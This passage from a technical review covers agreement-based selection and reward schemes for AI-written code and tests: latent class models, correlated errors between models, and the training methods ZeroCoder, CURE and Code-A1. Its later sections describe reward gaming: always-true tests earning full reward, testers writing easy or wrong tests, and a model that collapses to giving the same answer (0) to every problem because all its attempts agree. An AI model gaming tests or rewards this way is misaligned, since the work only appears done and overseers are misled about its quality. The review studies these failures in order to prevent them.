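| Independent tests | 605.0 | 179.7 | 83.5% |
| Hidden quantity for each patient | 48.6 | 42.3 | 74.7% |
| Some patients always classified correctly | 48.7 | 76.2 | 86.0% |

The independent model clearly fits badly. The other two fit almost equally well on the Pearson measure, yet one implies that the test misses 25% of infections and the other 14%. The model that implies 25% fits better on the likelihood-ratio measure, but that is not conclusive either, because when Erosheva and Joutard simulated 1,000 patients from the hidden-quantity model, the other of these two models fitted better on both measures.

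Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, report that ten or fewer diagnostic tests are typically not enough to tell such models apart. A pass matrix has far more tests, which could help. But more tests would not distinguish between the two explanations of the four doctors' answers, or show which group is right when solutions and tests share a misreading.

One response is to choose the form of dependence from knowledge of how the tests work, which *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes as the ideal. Albert and Dodd recommend reporting the range of estimates from several models. For the chlamydia test, that range would be 75% to 86% across the two dependence models.

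Their stronger remedy, developed in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), is to verify the true condition of some patients. The US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes their finding that even a small percentage of verified cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues, who studied the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, similarly consider partial verification necessary where few people are infected.

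### What a few verified labels can settle

The example of the four doctors shows why a few labels can be so useful. Under the second explanation, B is always right, so a single verified X-ray on which B is wrong would refute it. A is actually right on 79% of the X-rays on which A and B disagree, so checking three of those would have a 99% chance of refuting the second explanation. Checking ten X-rays at random would have a 97% chance, because B is wrong on 30% of all X-rays.

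Verified labels also resolve label swapping. If three doctors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the model's labels are about 90% correct in the right solution and 10% correct in the swapped one. Each verified label that matches the model's multiplies the odds of the right solution by about nine, so three matches raise the odds from even to more than 700 to one.

But a verified X-ray helps with all the others because the same doctors read them. A test belongs to only one coding problem, so each pass matrix can have its own swapped solution. In the earlier problem about removing repeated numbers, B4 favoured the misreading by 37,600 to one. A person can overturn that result by confirming that the list 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 3, but this does not show which group of solutions is correct in the next problem.

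We can use labels to measure how often shared mistakes occur across problems. With a reference solution, we can identify the wrong solutions and wrong tests and count how often those solutions pass those tests. This directly measures θ₀, which B4 otherwise has to take from its prior.

Suppose we do this for ten problems and find that shared mistakes reverse the vote in five. The standard error of this proportion is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.158, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.158, or about 0.31. The true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 96 problems, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 384.

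Even if none of the ten problems shows a reversal, the true share of problems with reversals could be as high as 26%. A failure that affects 5% of problems would be absent from a sample of ten 60% of the time. The 100,000 entries in each pass matrix do not make up for the small number of problems, because one misreading can determine most of the entries in a matrix.

Ten labelled problems are therefore enough to tell a very common failure from a rare one, or to roughly adjust one or two settings, as Fan and colleagues do with their selector's priors. Ten are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs or to predict which new problems will have it.

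### Weaver: a few labels and many verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that combines a few labels with agreement-based estimation. Weaver chooses among a language model's answers using imperfect verifiers, which include language models that act as judges and reward models trained to score answers. It uses *weak supervision*, a family of methods that combine several unreliable sources of labels.

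In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 verifiers scored them. Weaver then works in four steps:

1. Use verified answers to about 1% of the questions, or five to ten questions, to estimate the share of answers that are correct.
2. Use the same labels to choose a threshold that turns each score into a vote of "correct" or "incorrect".
3. Discard verifiers that give nearly every answer the same vote, unless the share of correct answers makes this plausible.
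4. Estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the remaining verifiers from how often each pair votes the same way, then choose the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

Step 4 assumes conditional independence, so Weaver does not model shared mistakes. Its advantage over a pass matrix is that the same verifiers judge the answers to every question, so it can estimate their accuracy from tens of thousands of items.

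The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions. The average also includes two sets of general knowledge questions.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 83.0 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
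| Average score from ten reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.9 |

With no labels and the threshold fixed at 0.5, the average was 79.0%. Using labels to adjust the threshold raised it to 84.5% with 1% of the questions labelled and to 87.5% with 5%, and further labels added nothing. The main result of 87.7% supposedly needed labels for only 1%, which conflicts with the 84.5% figure, so it is unclear exactly how much the first few labels help.

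Supervised methods that learn the verifiers' weights directly scored 20.1 points lower on average with labels for 1% of the questions than with labels for all of them. Weaver uses the 1% to estimate a few overall quantities and estimates each verifier's accuracy from agreement among the verifiers.

Adding verifiers to Weaver helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to correlated biases on hard questions. It also struggled on a set of competition mathematics problems with very few correct answers to find. None of the four sets in the main comparison involves writing code, so the results support the general approach more than its use with a coder and a tester.

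### Annotators from different sources

The third repair is meant to prevent shared mistakes. If the errors of any two of n equally good annotators have correlation ρ, their average vote is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of 500 tests is about as precise as that of five independent tests, and using 5,000 tests hardly improves it. Adding a different kind of test can therefore help more than adding many of the same kind.

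Jaffe and colleagues tried this in the DNA contest, where one task allowed only five classifiers. They used a simple vote to combine the classifiers they selected. Choosing the five with the highest estimated accuracy gave errors of 2.3%, 4.1% and 2.9% on the three datasets, while choosing at most one from each group lowered the errors to 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.5%.

Koukounari and colleagues consider independence more plausible when diagnostic tests rely on different scientific principles or measure different features of a disease. For code, there are several ways to vary the source, and each removes different mistakes:

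- **Other language models** can remove mistakes peculiar to one model. They may still share training data and common misconceptions, and measurements show that their errors are correlated. Even with judges from four developers, Balasubramanian and colleagues gained accuracy by modelling the dependence, although some of those judges came from the same developer.
- **Brute-force reference programs** replace a clever algorithm with a simple search, as in ExeCRE. This removes mistakes in the algorithm, such as a shortcut that fails on unusual inputs. If the same language model writes the slow program, however, it can misread the problem in the same way.
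- **Property checks** test a general requirement, for example that a sorted list is in order and contains the same elements as the input. They need no expected output for each input, so they avoid errors in calculating one. But they can miss wrong answers that satisfy the requirement. In the problem about repeated numbers, a check that no number appears twice in the output accepts both 1, 3 and the misread answer, 1, 2, 3. A stricter check could tell them apart, but its author would have to understand the problem correctly.
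- **Human tests** don't depend on a language model's calculations or habits. They cost more, so there are usually fewer of them, and people make shared mistakes too, as the Knight-Leveson experiment showed.

An ambiguous problem statement can mislead all of these sources at once. If 5% of statements lead every reader to the wrong interpretation, adding readers will not reduce the error rate below 5%. Someone who knows what the program is meant to do has to resolve the ambiguity. A small correction may be enough, as it was for the HumanEval problems that Ravuri and Amarasinghe clarified.

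## How often solutions and tests are wrong together

Shared mistakes make agreement-based selection fail only if they are common enough. Much of the dispute therefore depends on a measurable rate, θ₀, which is the probability that an incorrect solution passes a wrong test.

This rate has two parts. If s is the probability that the solution is also wrong on the test's input, and m is the probability that its output then matches the wrong one the test expects,

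θ₀ = s × m.

Inputs that are hard for both the coder and the tester raise s. Suppose incorrect solutions fail on 20% of inputs overall, but on 60% of the inputs for which the tester predicts a wrong output. Then s is 0.6, and θ₀ is 0.03 if wrong outputs are scattered (m = 0.05) or 0.54 if coder and tester usually follow the same misreading (m = 0.9). In the earlier example where 40% of the tests were correct, counting passed tests failed when θ₀ was above 0.4. For functions that return true or false, m is always 1, so difficulty alone can raise θ₀ above 0.4.

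Measuring dependence beyond difficulty requires comparing the coder and tester on the same input. If the coder gets an input wrong 40% of the time and the tester 30%, independent errors would make both wrong 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3). The average of this product over all inputs is the joint error rate that difficulty alone would produce. Excess dependence is the amount by which the actual joint error rate exceeds that average.

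*B4* measured θ₀ directly and found that it was mostly close to zero, but the problems were short and well known. Later studies of hard-to-find faults suggest that solutions and tests are wrong together far more often, especially when the tester has seen the code.

### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou and colleagues asked whether a language model writes worse tests once it has seen a faulty program. They used five models and Python problems from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, whose tasks often require external libraries. Each model wrote ten solutions per problem. The researchers discarded programs that were correct, crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. For each problem, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

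The same model then wrote tests under different conditions. In one, it saw only the problem description. In another, the researchers put the faulty program in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer and then asked for tests, as a programmer using an AI assistant might. A test counted as finding the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The table shows how many percentage points this share fell from the description-only level for each way of exposing the code.

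| Language model | Description and code | Summarize the code first | Reason step by step first | Check the tests afterwards | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

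Every difference is statistically significant, and none of the prompting methods removed the loss. When a model already had the code, adding the description improved the tests' fault detection by only 1.9 points. Tests based on deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP problems were still 10.6 to 14.0 points better than tests based on the full description and the code.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults, so the number of tests does not explain the loss. The inputs do not seem to explain it either. A test *triggers* a fault when it runs the program on an input where the program's output is wrong, and tests based on the description alone often did this at the lowest rate. They still found more faults, so their expected outputs were probably better, although the study did not check those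 outputs directly.

The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of seeing the code but can't measure the effect of sharing a model. The 75% of faults that the better tests missed may include both misreadings that the coder and tester share and faults that no test input triggered. Separating these would require a different model to write tests for the same faulty programs, and the study leaves independent test-writing models to future work.

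If the tester works from the description, the 25% figure is the more relevant one for selectors that use a pass matrix. It is pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to find.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring m. The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs from the same five models, including some written from deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. Fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered each fault. The researchers then drew sets of model-written tests that covered the code as thoroughly as possible. On average, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

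So when the tests triggered a fault, their expected outputs failed to expose it more than nine times out of ten. Many of those tests presumably expected the same wrong output that the program gave. Others may have been correct but too weak, such as tests that checked only that the output was a list. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often the tests expected the program's wrong output, and it applies to faults chosen for being hard to find.

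Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that triggered faults and asked the model for new expected outputs, showing it the description but not the code. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%, but the tests still missed most of the hard faults. The gain appeared in only one of the three kinds of test set, which is puzzling because all three received new expected outputs.

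### Tests written from the specification alone

Cuadron and Gupta tested larger pieces of software. Four language models each wrote a suite of tests from the specification alone. Cuadron and Gupta ran each suite on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs for the same request. They used repositories where the model that wrote the suite had also produced a wrong program. If we treat each suite as one test, the difference in the table is its discriminative power. The first three rows are percentages or differences in percentage points.

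| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program passes | 55.9 | 35.5 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
| Wrong program passes | 87.0 | 31.5 | 49.2 | 16.5 |
| Difference | −31.1 | +4.0 | −19.1 | +25.7 |
| Repositories with a wrong program | 7 | 8 | 10 | 20 |

For two of the four models, the wrong programs passed the model's test suites more often than the correct program did. These suites were worse than chance as annotators, even though the model wrote them without seeing any code. A selector that relied on them would tend to choose wrong programs.

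The numbers are rough because the wrong programs come from only seven to 20 repositories per model, while the correct programs come from a wider set. The 95% interval for the share of wrong programs that GPT-5.6's suites caught is 23% to 78%. A correct program can also fail because the tests require a detail that the specification left open, such as the wording of an error message. The model's own program may make the same choice as its tests and pass. This would affect the pass matrix in the same way as a shared mistake, even though neither the program nor the tests contradict the specification.

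### ExeCRE's check on shared bugs

Dong and colleagues checked whether shared bugs distort their Dawid-Skene estimates. They pooled 233 cases from four language models. Each case consisted of one problem and ten reference programs from one model. They grouped the wrong programs in each case by identical output. They reasoned that fewer groups meant more shared bugs, so if shared bugs undermined the method, ExeCRE would adopt wrong programs more often when there were fewer groups. The table converts their percentages into counts and adds the average group size.

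| Groups of wrong programs | Cases | Wrong programs out of ten | Wrong programs per group | Wrong adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6 (10.2%) |
| 2 | 41 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3 (7.3%) |
| 3 | 32 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1 (3.1%) |
| 4 | 21 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3 (14.3%) |
| 5 or more | 80 | 7.8 | at most 1.6 | 8 (10.0%) |

The rate of wrong adoptions stays between 3.1% and 14.3% with no clear trend. Dong and colleagues conclude that the estimates are robust to the dependence they observed.

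The check is weaker than it looks because the amount of sharing hardly varied. In every row, a typical group contained between one and two programs. The cases with a single group averaged only 1.9 wrong programs out of ten, so the correct programs were usually a large majority. In many of these cases the "group" must have been a single program, so no bug was shared. A better test would sort the cases by whether the largest wrong group outnumbers the correct programs, because the model is then likely to treat the wrong programs as correct.

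The check also leaves out every problem on which all ten programs were wrong. On those problems any adoption is a mistake, and a shared misreading can do the most harm. These problems probably account for many of ExeCRE's errors, since the check contains only 21 wrong adoptions across all four models, while DeepSeek-V3.2 alone had about 13 in the main experiment.

ExeCRE adopted the programs that its Dawid-Skene estimates rated as reliable, again with a threshold of 0.95. When all the problems were included, 88.5% of the programs adopted from GPT-5.2 were correct, as were 86.5% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2, 69.1% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 50.1% of those from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Agreement among a weak model's programs is therefore much poorer evidence of correctness than the same agreement among a strong model's. These figures do not separate errors caused by shared bugs from errors caused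 by rare bugs that the random inputs missed.

### Errors shared by different language models

The benefit of having a different language model write the tests depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Most measurements of this similarity come from tasks other than code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often they gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This rate is the multiple-choice equivalent of m.

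On the first leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing one strong model with another may therefore provide less independence than expected.

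However, random choice is an easy baseline to exceed. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated test-takers would often pick the same wrong one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models are wrong on the same items and tried the Dawid-Skene model as a remedy. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, for example whether the first implies the second. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

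The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under the earlier formula for equally correlated annotators, nine such judges provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Its true share may be larger, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a pair that is easy for people can be hard for every language model.

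The Dawid-Skene model did not close the gap. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right on the main set and three others. In the last set, the task is to choose the better of two responses.

| Method | MNLI (main set) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
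| Independent judges (estimated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than voting on two sets, better on one and the same on one. On three of the four sets, one judge was clearly better than the whole panel, and Dawid-Skene gave that judge too little weight. Using models from different families helped little. Errors were only slightly less correlated between families than within them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60.

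Shared errors should be less harmful in testing code than in judging sentences. The judges had only two or three possible answers, so their wrong answers were more likely to match than the wrong outputs of most programs would be. A test with the right expected output also catches any bug its input triggers, even if the model that wrote the test would have missed the bug when reading the program. Kohli acknowledges that correlations may be different for code review.

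Coding and testing are most alike at the start, when the coder and the tester both interpret a written description. The correlations Kohli found are therefore a better guide to shared misreadings than to mistakes in programming or arithmetic.

### Evidence from code

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had language models judge 2,700 attempted repairs of programs for 30 HumanEval problems. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the repairs. The judges were the same model, the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from another company. Each judge accepted the 70% of programs it rated most likely to be correct.

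To measure dependence, they took the share of incorrect programs that two judges both accepted and subtracted the share expected if the judges' errors were independent. For the two Qwen models, the excess was 6 percentage points. The correlation was 0.64, with a wide 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.94. The results imply that each model accepted roughly one in ten incorrect programs. If their errors were independent, both models would have accepted about 1% of the incorrect programs, but they both accepted about 7%.

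Low correlation is useful only in a judge that is also accurate. The correlation between Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek was only 0.02, which seems to support using different companies' models, but DeepSeek accepted more than half of all the incorrect programs. Of the programs it accepted, 24% were wrong, compared with 5% for Qwen2.5-7B judging its own repairs.

In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models repaired programs that had stopped working properly after a software upgrade. On 21 tasks, the researchers ran each of four models' tests on every model's repairs. A model's own tests caught its wrong repairs at least as well as other models' tests did, and the strongest model's tests worked best. This is the most direct comparison of same-model and different-model tests so far, and it suggests that the tester's ability matters more than its independence. However, the expected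 outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so the models chose only the inputs. The comparison shows whether a model overlooks the inputs that expose its own bugs, but it can't measure θ₀, because no test had a wrong expected output written by a model.

Another stage of that study suggests that a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Adding one well-chosen input reduced the share of wrong programs that went undetected from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs.

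Programs from different models also fail together. Ron and colleagues used AI agents built on models from several companies to produce 48 programs, in three programming languages, for the Knight-Leveson missile problem. On 429 of the million test inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131.

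Those averages imply that many programs failed on the same inputs. A three-program vote can fail only on the 429 shared inputs, so on average about 30% of all possible votes failed on each one. That would happen if about 18 of the 48 programs failed on each input, compared with at most eight of 27 in the original experiment. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which every agent had read. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a related "popularity trap", in which different models often write the same incorrect program, making it look like a consensus.

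### The missing experiment

None of these studies has both the model that wrote the solutions and other models write tests for them, predicting the expected outputs, and then checks the Dawid-Skene estimates against verified accuracies. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) sets up a preregistered comparison of test writers from the same and different providers, but it scores them on artificial bugs, which may not resemble the mistakes a coder and tester would share.

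The experiment would need several hundred problems with reliable reference solutions, including problems that a model always gets wrong. It could run as follows:

1. Two models of similar ability, A and B, each write many solutions and many tests for every problem. They work from the description alone, in separate conversations.
2. Every solution runs on every test, including the other model's tests.
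3. The reference solutions show which solutions and tests are correct. The researchers then calculate θ₀ separately for each pairing of coder and tester.
4. They fit the Dawid-Skene model to each pairing's pass matrix without using the reference solutions, and compare its estimates with the verified error rates of the tests.

Suppose step 3 gave these values of θ₀, which are invented for illustration:

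| | Tests by A | Tests by B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect solutions by A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Incorrect solutions by B | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The same-model average is (0.30 + 0.25)/2 = 0.275 and the different-model average is (0.20 + 0.15)/2 = 0.175. The difference of 0.10 estimates the effect of sharing a model. Using all four values largely cancels differences in ability between the models. Using only A's solutions would be misleading, because B might write better tests.

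Both testers should also predict outputs for the same inputs, many times each, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared mistakes. Suppose 40% of A's solutions wrongly output 17 for some input. If A's tests expect 17 for that input 30% of the time, a random solution and test by A share this mistake 12% of the time. If B's tests are wrong just as often overall but expect 17 only 5% of the time, a random solution by A and test by B share it 2% of the time. The input is equally hard for both testers, so the extra 10 points come from A's tests making the same mistake as A's solutions more often than B's tests do.

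Step 4 would test the Dawid-Skene model by comparing its accuracy estimates with the verified accuracies. If using the same model as coder and tester inflates the estimates, they should exceed the verified accuracies by more in those pairings than in the others. If the estimates are instead too high for all four pairings, the likely cause is the problem descriptions. The researchers could check this by clarifying the descriptions and repeating the experiment.

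## What happens when the estimates are used as training rewards

Using a selector's scores as training rewards changes the language model that writes the programs, while using them only to choose a program from a pass matrix does not. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes solutions with above-average scores more likely. If the selector supplies the scores, each update changes how often solutions and tests are right and how often they share a mistake. The selector relies on assumptions about these rates, so it may work on the original model's output but fail after a few hundred updates.

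### How ZeroCoder works

Fan and colleagues built ZeroCoder to train a coder and a tester without verified answers. One language model plays both roles, and each training step works as follows:

1. For each of 32 problems, the model writes eight solutions and eight tests from the description alone.
2. Every solution runs on every test, which gives a pass matrix.
3. A selector (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) picks a group of solutions. Each solution in the group gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
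4. Each test gets one point if a randomly chosen solution from that group passes it, and further points for failing altered copies of that solution. A test that does not run loses a point.
5. The update trains the coder on one step and the tester on the next.

Without the altered copies, a test that is always true could earn full reward, because every solution passes it. To prevent this, a mutation tool makes about 13 altered copies of the selected solution on average, each with a small change such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A test that catches half of them earns an extra 0.5 points early in training and 0.75 at the end. This bonus increases because the tester first has to learn to write valid tests.

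This only works if the selected solution must pass a test before the test gets credit for failing the copies. Otherwise a test with a nonsensical expected output would fail every copy and get about as much reward as a good test. The published formula lacks this condition, but the evaluation seems to apply it, because one untrained model's tests caught only 15% of the altered copies of reference solutions even though 31% of the tests failed the reference solutions.

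The solutions to a problem also have to earn different rewards, since each update compares a solution with the average for its problem. Fan and colleagues therefore filtered the problems before training by the *rank* of the pass matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. They kept problems with a rank of at least 2, where at least two solutions each pass some tests but don't pass the same set. This removes problems where every solution fails every test (rank 0) or passes every test (rank 1). The filter left between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the language model. Training without the filter gave worse results, as did requiring a rank of at least 4, which left fewer than 430 problems.

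The filter removes problems on which all solutions and tests follow the same misreading, because their matrices contain only ones. It keeps the earlier problem about repeated numbers, because that matrix has rank 2. Six solutions and six tests for that problem follow a misreading, and four of each are correct, so all three selectors reward the misreading. The altered copies do not help, because they are made from a misread solution, so a test with the same misreading can catch them.

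### Results for ZeroCoder

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest of the three language models in the study. The code score is the average percentage of problems solved across six sets. The test score is the average of the tests' accuracy and the share of altered copies they catch.

| Training | Code score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 43.6 |
| Coder only, tests written once at the start | 31.1 | 44.7 |
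| Coder only, new tests at each step | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1 | 50.6 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| ZeroCoder with B4 | 39.8 | 50.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B4 recalibrated on ten labelled problems | 42.2 | 54.1 |
| Verified solutions and tests | 43.2 | 55.0 |

Without labels, B4 improved the code score by 14.5% and the test score by 15.6% over the untrained model. With recalibration, the gains were 21.6% and 24.3%, close to those from training on verified answers.

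The 14.5% gain is the best of four label-free results. It comes from B4 with β₀ at 10⁴, and raising β₀ to 10⁵ reduces it to 4.6%.

The tests improved mainly by catching more altered copies. On LiveCodeBench, the share of copies they caught rose from 6.2% to 20.1% under B4, while the share of tests with the right expected output fell from 84.4% to 75.2%. But when Fan and colleagues removed the reward for catching copies from the recalibrated version, the code score fell from 42.2 to 35.3, barely above the untrained model's score.

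They attribute the poor results of coder-only training to tests that did not improve along with the coder. Another possible reason is that the coder-only versions reward a solution only if it passes every test, so one wrong test can deny the reward to all the correct solutions. If each of eight tests independently has a 75% chance of being right, all eight are right only 10% of the time. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of training the tester with the benefit of using a selector.

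### Selector drift

Fan and colleagues ran the selectors on 300 training problems at successive checkpoints during training and checked the selected solutions against official tests. For the fixed selectors, the share of selected solutions that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this *selector drift*.

This can happen with B4. When it selects an incorrect solution, the training rewards tests that agree with that solution, so incorrect solutions may pass wrong tests more often. But β₀ stays the same, so B4 still treats such passes as nearly impossible.

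The proposed remedy, DyB4, adjusts B4's two settings, α and β₀, before every training step. The current model writes solutions and tests for ten labelled problems, and DyB4 tries 80 combinations of the settings and uses the one that selects a correct solution for the most problems. This takes only 2% of the training time, and the solutions DyB4 selected were wrong less often than those the fixed selectors chose.

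For a fair comparison, the other selectors also received the ten labelled problems and their verified rewards. The best of these, CodeT, reached a code score of 37.4, compared with 42.2 for DyB4. DyB4 also did best on the other two language models. However, B4 with β₀ fixed at 10⁴ scored 39.8 without the labelled problems and 37.1 with them. Labels should not make the coder worse, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

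With ten problems, the 80 combinations of settings can get only 11 different scores, so many must tie. This may not matter much, since using 50 or 100 labelled problems gave similar results. A more serious limit is that some mistakes remain whatever the settings. In the problem about repeated numbers, for example, B4 ranks the misreading higher at all 80 combinations.

### CURE and Code-A1 use verified answers

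CURE, Wang and colleagues' method for training one model as both coder and tester, needs no ground-truth code, but every training problem comes with verified tests. A solution's reward is the number of verified tests it passes, so the model's own tests don't affect that reward.

CURE also uses the verified tests to set the rewards for the generated tests. A solution counts as correct if it passes every verified test. If every correct solution passes a generated test, the test earns one point for each incorrect solution that fails it. If any correct solution fails the test, the test loses one point for each incorrect solution that passes it.

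In the problem about repeated numbers, a correct test would earn six points, a test that follows the misreading would lose six, and a test that every solution passes would earn nothing. So CURE penalizes shared mistakes that ZeroCoder can reward, provided the verified tests expose them and at least one solution is correct.

CURE improved two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. On average, the accuracy of the tests they generated rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the share of problems they solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave a test one point if all correct solutions passed it. Under this reward, incorrect solutions passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

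Wang and colleagues also used a tester trained with CURE to supply all the rewards for another model, which improved about as much as it did with verified tests. This shows that a good tester can replace verified tests for a while. But the tester had learned from verified tests and did not change during the second training run, so the experiment provides little evidence about a coder and tester that start without labels. They leave that case to future work.

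*Code-A1* requires even more verified information. In that paper, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train the coder and the tester as separate models. The coder gets a higher reward when its solutions pass tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when those solutions fail. They argue that a single model that can see its own code while writing tests may learn to write easy tests, because its solutions then get a higher reward.

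Opposed rewards create a different problem, because the tester's surest way to make a solution fail is to write a test that expects a wrong output. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test input on a reference solution and replacing any wrong expected output with the right one. Half of the tester's reward also depends on how many of its tests were valid before this correction.

With 3-billion-parameter models, Code-A1 averaged 66.2% across three sets of problems. Training on human-written tests gave 65.1%, and training a single model as both coder and tester gave 64.7%. With 7-billion-parameter models, all three methods scored within 0.4 points of one another.

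In Code-A1, letting the tester see the code raised the smallest coder's HumanEval+ score from 68.7% to 72.7%. Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing faulty code made tests worse, but in their study the model had to supply the expected outputs. Code-A1 uses the reference solution to correct those outputs, so the tester can use the code to find inputs that expose bugs without copying the code's mistakes into the tests.

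### How rewarding agreement can collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler agreement reward in mathematics. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every answer that matched the most common one received a reward of 1. On two sets of training problems, the model's best results were about as good as those from training with verified answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply as the reward jumped.

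By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar example from science problems. A model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

A calculation with three answers per problem shows why this happens. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. An answer gets the reward if at least one of the other two matches it. A right answer is therefore rewarded with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and a wrong one with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Training makes the wrong answer more common, which increases its advantage at the next step.

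If p is the probability of the right answer, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the sign depends on p in the same way for any odd number of answers. On each problem, training therefore moves the model towards the answer it already gives most often.

That explains why wrong answers become more confident, but not why unrelated problems end up with the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. The model's preference on each problem depends partly on parameters specific to that problem and partly on parameters that all the problems share, such as a general tendency to answer 0. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameters receive all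 of it. A small shared bias then has more time to grow before the individual preferences settle. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F\*/F₀)) problems,

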